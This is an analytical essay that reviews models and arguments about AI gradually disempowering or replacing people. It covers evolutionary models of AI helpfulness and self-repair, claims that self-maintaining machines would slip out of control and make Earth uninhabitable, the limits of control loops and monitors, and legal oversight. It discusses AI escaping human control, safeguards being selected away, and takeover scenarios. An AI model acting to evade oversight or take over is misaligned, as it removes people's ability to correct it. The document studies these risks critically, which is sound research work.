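The evidence is mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a measurably flattering model improved people's accuracy, on average, on questions with a correct answer. It also found little evidence that market forces or users' choices make flattery more distorting. People may therefore target their help well enough when they can check the results, but less well in matters that are harder to check, such as a quarrel with a friend.

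In an emergency, people also find it hard to make a lineage's rescue depend on its behaviour, and the more essential the lineage, the harder this becomes. In September 2008, the American government let the bank Lehman Brothers fail but rescued the insurer AIG the next day, largely because so many other firms depended on AIG. Similarly, a hospital whose booking system has collapsed will want it restored that day, whatever the AI behind it has done for public health.

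### How the influence can fade

So far, people's influence depends on fixed values of s and R. Lo and Zhao also derive ways these values could change as the two populations grow, which makes the model more informative than one that assumes a decline.

A lineage might invest in repairing itself, for instance by paying for backup data centres. With human repair capacity set at 1 and targeting at 95%, each unit of growth that a lineage gives up to help people provides 9 units of protection in a shock. If a unit spent on self-repair provides less than 9, selection favours helping people. If it provides slightly more, the helpful share that selection favours drops from 0.15 straight to zero. The lineage still gives up about 1.5% of its normal growth for protection, but all of it goes to self-repair.

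A gradual improvement in repair technology could thus cause a sudden change in behaviour. But Lo and Zhao take the productivity of self-repair as given, so they derive what happens if it passes the threshold but not whether it will.

Human help can also be spread over too many AIs to have much effect. Suppose R is now 0.02, so the favoured share under perfect targeting is 0.18. If the AI population grows tenfold and people can do no more repairs than before, each instance receives a tenth as much human help. R rises to 0.20 and the share falls to 0.004, even though self-repair has not improved.

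The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without people, because the AI population eventually outgrows human help. Otherwise, shocks keep cutting the population back. In one simulation of this kind, helpfulness vanished during long calm periods and returned each time shocks had reduced the number of instances. The argument also assumes that people must divide their help among instances, as an engineer divides working hours. This isn't true of all help, since a software patch can serve a million copies as easily as one.

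People may also leave judging AI to others, because judging takes time and money while everybody benefits if AI becomes more helpful. In the model, some people judge carefully and the rest help at random. Even if the careful ones never make a mistake and AI cannot repair itself, more than 71% of people must judge before selection favours any helpfulness (with p = 0.02 and c = 0.10). If judges gain nothing that others don't, judging dies out in the model because the people who skip it do slightly better.

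Private benefit can keep people judging, but only if enough people already take part. If the burden of judging is half of what a careful judge would privately gain if everybody judged, judging is worthwhile only while more than about 83% of people do it. Below that level, people stop judging, AI becomes less helpful, and judging becomes even less worthwhile. Rapid growth in AI can sometimes reverse this decline by raising the stakes before too many people have stopped.

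In Lo and Zhao's model, the decline is slow because a tendency to judge passes from parents to children. Real people would more likely copy their neighbours. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies users who imitate whatever works for others and can pay to check whether a developer's product is safe. In its simulations, developers ended up making only safe products when checking was cheap, even though the penalty for unsafe products was too small to make safety worthwhile by itself.

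When checking cost an eighth of what a safe product was worth to the user, behaviour cycled. Users checked less once products were safe, developers then cut corners, and users became vigilant again. When checking cost a quarter of that value, users stopped checking, developers stopped working on safety, and users then abandoned the products. Users in the model had that option, but leaving may be harder for someone whose bank and tax office both run on the same AI.

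Not everyone has to do the judging, though. An earlier model, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), gives this work to regulators and finds that it can produce trustworthy AI if users base their trust on how well the regulators perform and regulation isn't too expensive. Taxpayers can also fund one competent testing institute far more easily than 71% of them can become competent testers. Lo and Zhao's result is therefore strongest as an argument against leaving the judging to individuals.

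### When some helpfulness is not enough

Selection might favour some helpfulness and still leave people worse off. Lo and Zhao describe human population growth as:

human growth = g + E·(f·G − (1 − f)·D)

Here g is the growth rate people would have without AI. G is the good that helpful activity does and D is the damage that other activity does. E measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. As AI becomes very abundant, people keep growing only if the helpful share is above:

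(D − g/E_max) / (G + D)

where E_max is the highest level that exposure can reach. If exposure has no limit and helpful activity does as much good as the rest does damage, AI must help at least half the time. A share of 0.20 would be enough only if helping did more than four times as much good as not helping did damage. At a share of 0.15, it would have to do nearly six times as much.

The conditions for survival are therefore stricter than those for having any helpfulness. If people needed a share of just 0.10, the minimum targeting accuracy in the earlier example would rise from 85.5% to 91.5%, and the highest tolerable level of self-repair would fall from 0.20 of human capacity to 0.10.

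In the model, if there is too little helpfulness and AI can outgrow people without their help, AI becomes ever more abundant and the human population shrinks towards zero. With enough helpfulness, both populations grow forever. Neither outcome allows for shortages of land or energy, which the Lotka-Volterra equations at least represent through carrying capacities.

### A race that early failures help people win

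In the fullest version of the model, people's repair capacity grows with their number, so human growth and helpful AI reinforce each other. Lo and Zhao simulated this loop with shocks in 10% of generations, a helping cost of 20% and a targeting accuracy of 98%. People needed the helpful share of AI to reach 0.32, which was possible once their repair capacity was nearly six times AI's.

At the start they were well short of that, but AI was still scarce enough for the human population to grow. In one run, five shocks during the first human generation slowed AI's growth. The helpful share passed 0.32 in the fourth generation, and people then prospered indefinitely. Another run began identically but had only one early shock. AI multiplied faster, the damage outpaced human population growth, and a shrinking population could do fewer repairs. Helpfulness fell to zero, and the human population declined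 toward zero.

People passed the threshold within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 random sequences of shocks. That figure depends on the chosen numbers and starting point, so it is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that the same rules and starting point can lead to opposite outcomes, with the difference arising early. Anything else that slowed AI's initial growth would presumably help people as those five shocks did. The good outcome is permanent only because AI's capacity for self-repair never improves in these runs.

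The simulations also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. Lo and Zhao tested how long adjustment might take, using populations that started mostly helpful. During the first human generation, the average helpful share stayed at 0.87 or higher, even in a case where it would eventually fall to 0.20. People in that generation could easily conclude that AI was reliably helpful. The share typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to get close to its final value.

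The delay may be much shorter for AI that improves itself. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao compare populations that adapt through inheritance alone with others that also learn. Learning speeds up adaptation, and agents that generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still, provided that learning is effective enough. Lo and Zhao also consider direct human control over copying, which can favour genuine helpfulness within limits, though its effects may fade once control ends.

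### AI that cannot repair itself

The outlook is different if AI depends entirely on people to recover from shocks. Lo and Zhao simulated such a case with a targeting accuracy of only 80%. Selection favoured a helpful share of 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed, so the human population declined as AI spread. With fewer people to make repairs, each shock destroyed more of the AI population. The AI population eventually collapsed, the human population recovered, and AI began to grow again.

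Lo and Zhao prove that in this case AI cannot drive the human population to zero if people's exposure has an upper limit. This protection is a balancing feedback that follows from the equations. It doesn't require AI to reach a certain level of helpfulness, or to understand that it is destroying the people who repair it.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. The theorem rules out a steady approach to zero, but it sets no minimum population, and the simulation allows fractions of a person. A real population that fell from eight billion to a few thousand might never recover, and the survivors might no longer know how to restart a power station. The decline could also be terrible for those who lived through it. The constraint would disappear if AI could repair itself just well enough to keep growing.

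### A model with governance built in

Chakraborty's model of April 2026 leads to a more hopeful view, in which governance makes coexistence stable. It tracks each person's and each AI system's physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy, plus how freely each AI system develops. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the equation is:

x′ = b − (Q + G + K − M)·x − ν·x³

The states of all the people and systems together make up x. Outside support is b, ordinary damping is Q, governance is G, conflict is K and mutual benefit is M. The last term keeps growth within bounds. Chakraborty proves that there is a single stable balance when Q + G + K is large enough compared with M.

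Much of that stability comes from how the equation is built. Governance has the same sign as damping, so adding governance makes the stability condition easier to meet, however the governing is done. The theorem does not account for regulators that act too late or that AI companies have captured. Oddly, conflict also has the same sign, so more conflict makes the system more stable too.

Chakraborty gives society a coexistence score, which subtracts points for conflict, and assumes that society always moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest. The theorem that the score never falls is therefore true by construction. A pessimist would object that firms and states follow their own scores, which can rise while society's falls.

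A stable balance is also not necessarily a good one. For example, suppose x is the same for people and AI, with b = 0.1, ordinary damping of 1, mutual benefit of 2, ν = 1 and no conflict. Without governance, there is a good outcome at about x = 1.05 and a bad one at −0.95, with a tipping point at −0.10 between them. Adding governance of 1.5 removes the bad outcome and the tipping point, but x then always settles at 0.19, far below the good outcome that was possible without governance.

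Chakraborty's own simulations show a similar trade-off. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance. It was only 0.320 without governance, when AI came to dominate, and 0.352 with excessive governance, which prevented domination but held back useful development. After a shock to governance, the heavily governed system took 85 time units to recover, while the moderately governed one recovered from every shock tested within 7.4.

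Chakraborty also tried a grid of 1,225 starting points with different levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which both sides stayed tied together with little benefit. The initial level of AI development had the most effect on the outcome. A system that meets the stability condition allows only one outcome, so it can't produce these results. The simulations are more informative than the theorem because they allow for outcomes in which people lose.

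The 52.5% is unrelated to Lo and Zhao's 52%. The first is a share of starting points on a grid, and the second is a share of random sequences of shocks from a single start. Neither is a probability that people will do well. In both models, though, the outcome depends on how far AI has advanced before human influence takes hold.

### Damage, head counts and missing numbers

Neither model explains how AI would harm people. Lo and Zhao assume that any AI activity that isn't helpful damages human population growth, and that the damage increases as AI becomes more abundant. But if AI could at most slow human growth, without stopping it, the required helpful share would be zero or less, and people would survive even if AI never helped them. Defending the gloomier result would require saying what the damage is, such as competition for farmland, and estimating how large it could get.

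The model's parameters are also unmeasured. Nobody has a record of shocks that wipe out every AI instance people don't restore, and ordinary outages are a poor substitute because the instances usually come back within hours. Even p/c depends on the generation length the modeller chooses. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from broad ranges, assuming no self-repair and no rewards. Selection favoured some helpfulness in 7.9% of the combinations, and enough for human survival in 2.4%.

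Those numbers mostly reflect the ranges of values tested, so they are less alarming than they look. Making helping less of a burden raised the 2.4% figure to 20.1%, and rewards worth 20% of normal growth raised it to 36.4%. When Lo and Zhao combined more frequent shocks, more accurate targeting, a lower burden of helping and smaller human needs, it reached 99.7%. Giving AI a tenth of people's self-repair capacity reduced the share of the original combinations with any helpfulness from 7.9% to about 5%. The exercise is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure than for predicting what will happen.

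Population is a poor measure of how well people are doing. Japan's population has been shrinking for more than a decade, yet its people live longer than almost anyone else. Lo and Zhao assume that without AI the human population would always grow, but that assumption is already false in many rich countries for reasons unrelated to AI.

Population size is a poor measure of influence. In Lo and Zhao's model, people have influence through s, the accuracy with which they direct their help. Once self-repair passes its limit, human help still makes the AI population larger but no longer affects how it behaves. The human population could keep growing for generations after that, so its size would not show that people had lost influence. Even in the best outcome, where AI helps often enough for both populations to grow forever, people can reward AI for providing the service the modeller chose in advance,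 but they cannot ask for a different one.

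## Incompatible physical needs: the argument that human loss is inevitable

In Lo and Zhao's model, people lose their influence over AI once it can repair itself well enough. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that people would also eventually die out, because machines that could maintain themselves would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable. He argues this would happen even if their designers had made them friendly and they never planned any harm.

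Remmelt Ellen, Roman Yen and Will Petillo have developed the argument under the name "substrate needs convergence". A substrate is the material a system is made of, which is flesh for people and mostly silicon and metal for computers, and its needs are the physical conditions it requires. "Convergence" is the claim that a machine population's effects on the world will drift towards producing those conditions, whatever goals the machines began with.

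Ellen (2025), in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, limits the argument to "fully autonomous" AI, meaning a system that keeps learning and could maintain itself even if all living things disappeared. It would have to run mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, and replace every part that wore out. Luna, by contrast, would stop running if nobody paid for its electricity. Ellen does not expect a fully autonomous system within the next few years, and mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build one, because human workers are adaptable, heal themselves and can be dismissed in a downturn, whereas a company has already paid for its machines. Even if the argument is right, then, Landry's outcome is inevitable only once a fully autonomous system exists.

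Part of the conclusion also follows from the definition alone. A system that can persist without people does not need them, so people have already lost any leverage that came from being needed. The further claim that such a system would destroy them still has to be derived.

### From worn-out parts to an uninhabitable planet

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines and living things need different physical conditions.
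2. Machine parts whose effects help them persist become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.
3. No control system can detect and correct all such effects that endanger people.
4. The environment therefore drifts beyond what people can survive.

Suppose an autonomous system makes several versions of a coolant pump, and one version leaks a chemical that slows corrosion in nearby machinery. Factories with that pump last longer and produce more parts, including more of the same pumps. Nobody chose the leak, and no program contains the goal of spreading the chemical. If the chemical is poisonous to people, the monitors can scrap the pump if they notice, but otherwise the pump and its chemical keep spreading. Ellen expects uncorrected effects like this to accumulate.

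Landry also expects matter to flow in one direction, from living things to machines. Living things recycle matter, as when fungi rot a fallen tree and a new tree grows from what is left. But no living thing can feed on a server, while machines could take atoms and energy from living things, so the living world would shrink as the machine world grew. Ellen writes that people would be useless to such machines as workers but "useful as prey".

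### Whether machines need a different planet

Making computers requires conditions that would kill a person, but only in certain places, and insulating a furnace is much easier than heating a planet. Factories melt silicon at about 1,400°C and etch chips with toxic chemicals. Yet chip factories operate near large cities, and people in protective suits work inside them at room temperature. Similarly, a potter can fire clay at 1,200°C a few metres from where she eats lunch.

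Proponents reply that temperature is the easy case, because a machine population would need countless subtler conditions that nobody monitors. That is possible, but a sealed building can supply the conditions they name, such as air with little oxygen or water.

Living bodies are also a poor source of materials. They consist mainly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which air, water and rock contain in far larger amounts. Matter also flows both ways between machines and living things, since microbes can corrode steel and people recycle electronics. Competition for land and sunlight is a more plausible danger. If machines covered the world's farmland with solar panels, people would starve even if the air stayed breathable.

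Proponents come close to accepting this when they argue that computers made of carbon would still compete with people for resources, just as humans outcompeted chimpanzees, whose bodies are very similar to ours. This is a fair point, but it turns the argument into one about ordinary competition, and species generally compete less when they live on different things. Machines with very different needs from ours might therefore take less from people than machines with similar needs, unless their waste was poisonous.

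### Selection inside a single machine

One objection is that a single dominant AI would have no rivals, so it would not evolve. Ellen answers that even a single AI is a population of parts. The parts wear out, their replacements vary slightly, and some versions last longer or get built more often. Anyone who denies that any selection occurs would have to claim that none of quadrillions of variants ever had the slightest advantage.

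That is convincing, but it doesn't establish how strong the selection would be or whether it would harm people. For example, a longer-lasting bearing can spread without hurting anybody. The system could also inspect its parts and stop making the dangerous ones.

The human body has a similar problem: a cell that escapes the body's limits can multiply faster than its neighbours and become a cancer. The body suppresses most such cells for decades. Elephants have many more cells than people but don't get more cancer, perhaps partly because they carry extra copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from multiplying. A larger system is therefore not necessarily worse at controlling its parts.

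Ellen has a good reply to comparisons between AI safeguards and the body's defences. Evolution preserves defences against disease because they protect the body that has them. A safeguard that makes machines spare people does not protect the machines, and it uses resources they could spend on growth, so machines that lost it would spread faster. Selection would therefore constantly work against safeguards, but they would not necessarily fail. Hendrycks's argument about selfish AI is limited in the same way, because a small growth advantage disappears if people or other machines remove enough of the selfish copies.

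### How much control is enough

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Nobody fully controls a ship either, so what matters is whether people can control AI well enough. Ellen reasonably sets the standard at a reliable guarantee that the chance of AI causing human extinction stays acceptably low for about 500 years.

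Ellen describes control as a loop with five steps. The controller detects what is happening, models it, simulates the consequences, compares them with what people need, and corrects the dangerous ones. Every step misses something, because sensors can't track every molecule and small errors in a simulation can grow, as they do in weather forecasts. If each step works for 99% of dangerous effects, the whole loop corrects only about 95% of them.

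If these misses are random, the controller can try again, and after three rounds only about one effect in 8,500 remains. But if the sensors cannot detect a certain chemical at all, further rounds won't help, and selection will favour machines that leak it. The argument holds only if there are blind spots of this kind that stay hidden until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

People have corrected a dangerous effect even after missing it for decades. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they seemed safe, and nobody foresaw that they would damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals, and the layer is slowly recovering. But those governments represented people who needed the ozone layer, and a machine system would have the same reason to act only if it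 cared about people.

Engineers can also protect a machine's safety rules by storing several copies. Suppose there are nine, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the system repairs them annually. If the failures are independent, the chance that most copies fail in the same year is about one in 10²⁸.

Ellen accepts that a computer can easily repair a corrupted file if it has an intact copy, but thinks it is much harder to say what counts as an error in a system that keeps learning. The word "kill", for example, may appear in a film title, a plan to block a law, or a threat, and nine identical copies of the system could all misunderstand it in the same way. Discussing an earlier essay, *The Control Problem*, Ellen complains that researchers with backgrounds in mathematics or physics tend to overlook such practical difficulties.

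A reader of Ellen's 2025 essay proposes a core that never changes its goals and supervises adaptable machines that can't survive without it. Ellen argues that any controller able to keep up with them would have to keep learning, so it would need its own controller, and so on without end. But a doctor can learn about new drugs for 40 years and still want her patients to recover. No one knows whether a machine could keep its goals that stable for centuries, and defining fully autonomous AI as a system that keeps learning doesn't answer that question.

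### "No People as Pets"

People might survive alongside such machines if a barrier kept the machines and their poisons out. Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* argues that no barrier would last. People would be too weak to maintain it, and the machines would have no reason to, because people could offer them nothing in return. The barrier would also have to be perfect forever, because one self-copying machine could slip through a hole and multiply.

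Landry reduces all trade to three basic markets, for physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Self-maintaining machines would be stronger and cleverer than people and would build their own successors, so people would have nothing to sell in any of these markets.

Australia's experience with rabbits partly supports the point about barriers. Rabbits had spread into Western Australia before workers finished a fence to keep them out. A breach need not be final, since Australians killed most of the country's rabbits with a virus in the 1950s. But the survivors evolved resistance, and the population partly recovered.

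The claim about trade is weaker. A landowner can rent out a field without doing any work, which fits none of the three markets well. Landry could answer that machines would take the field, but then people would lose it because they couldn't defend it, not because they had nothing to sell.

Trade is also not the only reason to look after someone, since people feed elderly cats that no longer catch mice. Critics therefore object that Landry has only restated the alignment problem, because a machine that gained nothing from people could still protect them if its designers managed to make it care about them.

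Landry replies that caring itself depends on physical needs. An agent needs energy to act, and Landry thinks two agents' aims stay aligned over time only to the extent that they get and use energy in similar ways. This claim has little support in nature. Bees and flowers help each other even though they get their energy very differently, and two lions with the same metabolism will fight over a carcass.

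### Sacred cows and scheduled shutdowns

A machine that cared about people would still have to resist selection for a very long time. One critic offers India as an example of such lasting restraint, since many Hindus there have refused for centuries to eat cows, though they easily could. Proponents reply that almost every machine would have to show the same restraint, since a few exceptions could multiply. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the custom has an economic use, because a family without land can let its cow graze on other people's land. If so, the example is weaker evidence that restraint can survive when it brings no benefit.

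A comment on *Designing for perpetual control*, a later essay by Ellen, objects that humanity is also a population that never stops learning, so the same logic should apply to people. Proponents accept that people may destroy themselves, but think our dependence on the living world restrains us, because we suffer when we damage it. Machines that didn't need the living world would lack that restraint. This difference is real, but machines that cared about people would have their own reason to protect what people need. Not all of them would have to be trustworthy, if the trustworthy ones could stop the rest early.

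An AI that cared about people and accepted Landry's argument might shut itself down before it became dangerous. A reader of Ellen's essay suggests that such an AI could schedule its own destruction and let people start a fresh copy. Proponents of Landry's argument think relying on this would be reckless, because the AI might have other goals by then. They are right to be cautious, but extinction is not inevitable if scheduled restarts could work.

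### Certain eventually, but when?

An event can be certain over infinite time and still very unlikely within the next few centuries. If machines have a one-in-a-million chance each year of drifting irreversibly out of control, they are almost certain to do so within ten million years, but the chance within 500 years is only 0.05%. If the annual chance is 1% instead, the chance within 500 years is more than 99%.

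Even infinite time does not guarantee failure if control keeps improving. If the annual chance of failure starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total chance over all future time is only about 18%. A proof of inevitability would have to rule out this kind of improvement. In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen dismisses as a nitpick the objection that nobody can be 100% certain of an impossibility. A separate difficulty is that even if we were certain that control would eventually fail, we would not know how soon to worry.

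Ellen estimates that fully autonomous AI would cause human extinction within hundreds of years at most. It would inherit abilities that took life billions of years to evolve, copy software in milliseconds, and build new hardware in weeks. It would also change its surroundings in larger steps than people do, because today's Earth is far from ideal for machines. These are good reasons to expect faster change than in biology, but AI controllers would be faster too.

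Ellen leaves the calculation of rates to others. The essay's one projection is that if energy use keeps growing along its historical curve, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. By a rough calculation, this would require growth of about 3% a year, and at 1.5% it would take about 800 years. The projection also assumes that energy use would keep growing even as the oceans boiled, and it applies to all technology, so it doesn't estimate how fast machines would evolve.

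One of Ellen's readers expects the drift to be too weak to measure before the Sun dies. That reader hasn't calculated a rate either.

### Room beyond Earth

Machines might not need the Earth, since space has constant sunlight, plenty of metal, and no oxygen to rust it. Some might leave, but proponents of the inevitability argument say others would stay because staying would take fewer resources, and those would go on multiplying here. Proponents compare expecting the machines to leave to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island.

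This is a good answer to the claim that abundant resources elsewhere would automatically protect people. But it assumes that the machines could not enforce a rule against using the Earth. A system that wanted to protect people could build its factories elsewhere and remove any machines that stayed behind. It would give up much less by doing this because it could use the resources in space.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

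Proponents also appeal to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns the behaviour of programs, meaning what output, if any, they give for each input. According to the theorem, if some programs have a certain property of this behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever order a dam's gates to open. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without letting it send any orders, then orders the gates to open if P finishes. The new program would be safe only if P never finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that this is impossible.

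So no safety checker can cover all programs, always answer and never be wrong. But engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. If a program can only display the temperature, anyone who reads its code can see that it will never open the gates. Engineers can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to run any program it doesn't approve.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system, although it may take impractically long. He extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, and finds that no general algorithm can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed restricting AI to finite systems that always finish their computations.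 Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee would have to cover every finite system the AI might turn itself into.

This result also still allows protection through careful design. Suppose an AI can rewrite everything except a small filter that blocks every order to open the gates. The filter blocks those orders however the AI rewrites the rest, so nobody has to predict the rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita treats protections of this kind as sacrifices, because each gives up some freedom to change, some speed or some exactness. That seems right, but these protections can still be worth having.

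Proponents of Landry's argument concede that people can verify some programs, but doubt that anyone could restrict a fully autonomous AI to writing verifiable ones. That doubt is about what engineers can enforce, so Rice's theorem doesn't support it. The theorem also covers only what programs compute, not their physical effects. Engineers could prove that a coolant pump's software was correct and still not know that the pump was leaking.

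### The missing proof

Landry has set out the reasoning in a mix of computer programs and specialised prose. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a late-2024 plan for a project led by Ellen, acknowledged that nobody had yet turned the reasoning into a theorem that other researchers could check.

The plan includes a simplified model that Landry worked out over five conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. The aim was to find out when no alignment system could keep the AI's output acceptable. In Sandberg's description, the model represents the AI and the alignment system as functions that take in and output strings of zeros and ones. Each function has some degree of complexity and "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly it scrambles its input. If a function is very hashy, the only way to learn its output may be to run it.

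The team hoped to draft a paper by April 2025, and left the step from uncontrollable AI to human extinction for later. That June, researchers including Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy were due to meet at the University of Louisville for the *Limits to Control Workshop*. Its reading list still described a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming. No formal proof of either step appears to have come out since.

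A theorem about the simplified model could show that some AI systems are too unpredictable to control. To prove Landry's conclusion, researchers would also have to show that every self-maintaining machine system is this unpredictable, and that its uncontrolled effects would eventually kill people.

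## Counterforces: law, institutions, design and public resistance

Landry's argument starts from machines that don't need people. No such machines exist yet, and in the meantime people who dislike how AI affects them can strike, sue, vote for another party or break the equipment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include surprisingly little about such resistance.

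### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI add up until society collapses. Both scenarios rely heavily on feedback, but only on the reinforcing kind, where each loss makes the next one more likely. In both, the people who are losing out mostly do nothing to stop it.

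Jedlička argues that real societies would interpret what was happening to them, and that their interpretation would change what happened next. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management caused the layoffs. A prediction can also defeat itself. If enough people come to believe that AI will take away their influence, they may force governments to restrict it first. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in the course of events that people cause by anticipating a technological singularity.

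Jedlička also expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than nineteenth-century weavers did. Early signs include hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike.

The criticism applies to some formal models too. Wu and colleagues' equations contain no term for people who notice their skills fading and decide to rely on AI less. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect an automated security force to contain it. Jedlička concedes that uprisings can fail and that suppressing one may strengthen the government. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether resistance would work than about whether people would resist.

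### When resistance works

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, failed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the mills kept mechanising. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, even though the courts hanged 19 of them and sent hundreds to Australia. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. A farmer lived among his labourers and owned hayricks that anyone could set alight at night. The machines also saved him little in winter, when labour was cheap.

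Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. The studios had no other source of scripts they trusted.

Someone who defends the gradual disempowerment thesis can accept all of these cases and argue that resistance succeeds when the other side needs or fears the people resisting. On this view, a studio that needed no writers could have waited indefinitely, and a farmer with robot guards could have kept his machines.

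A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on this reply. Let L be the share of influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. AI causes further loss at a rate of d a year, and resistance wins some of it back:

L′ = d − L·(1 − L)

The factor L represents people resisting more as they have more to complain about, and 1 − L represents their resistance becoming less effective as they lose the means to resist. With d at 0.16, a loss that starts small settles at 0.2. If d then rises to 0.3, resistance is too weak to stop the loss at any level, because L·(1 − L) never exceeds 0.25, and the loss passes 0.8 after a little over eight years. Once the loss is above 0.8, returning d to 0.16 does not stop it from growing.

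Without the factor 1 − L, the loss would settle at 0.3 and fall back to 0.16 once the pressure eased. Jedlička has a good case for including some balancing feedback, but it is harder to tell whether that feedback weakens as people lose leverage.

Researchers could test how much leverage matters by comparing groups of workers with similar grievances whose employers depend on them to different degrees. If workers win about as much by striking at a firm that can run for six months without staff as at one that stops the same day, leverage matters less than pessimists think. Researchers could also follow one long dispute to see whether protesters win less in each round as the technology spreads. If a government that had automated its police and drew most of its revenue from AI companies still gave way to unarmed protesters, that would be strong evidence against the pessimists. No government is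 in that position, so researchers cannot yet study the most informative cases.

### A legal duty of human oversight

Law can directly require human influence over AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

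The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Such a duty preserves influence only if human reviewers catch errors, and often they don't. In a German experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

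Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. In laboratory searches that resembled baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Better AI could have the same effect on its reviewers. If a system errs in 1% of cases and its reviewer misses 30% of the errors, only 0.3% of decisions go wrong. But the reviewer then corrects just 0.7% of decisions, so it would be hard to notice if she stopped trying.

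Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers on a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made software show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had said and the family's records.

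This suggests that a duty of oversight stops working when a reviewer gets every fact from the system, or from another AI system that summarises the file, and so has nothing to check the system's output against. It also stops working when a reviewer must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Reviewers who never do the work themselves may also lose the skill to judge it.

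A weak duty of human oversight can even do harm. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. An agency can buy a faulty system, assign a clerk to oversee it, and blame the clerk for its errors.

### Licences and the power to block a model

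A regulator could also act before a system reaches any clerk. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and in what else the government could demand:

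| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | limits on how fast capabilities grow, and required levels of human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act matters most for human influence because it covers models that companies use only internally. It would let the regulator limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of that development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A company such as OpenAI, which delegates more of its research to agents every month, might have to show that people were still directing the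 research.

The bills are also evidence for Jedlička's view. Within months, politicians went from calling for action to writing detailed legislation, though much of what they fear has not happened yet. But none of the three bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would provide emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, a delay of one and a half to six AI generations in Lo and Zhao's model.

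The power to block models is useful only if the regulator can tell which ones to block. In its June comments on an earlier blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that how much a pre-release test constrains companies depends on the responsible agency's staff and tools. It suggested that, with only about five leading companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The number of models could still be a problem. If each company finished a model every two months and each test took a team six weeks, the regulator would need about four teams working all year, and far more if it also tested every internal version.

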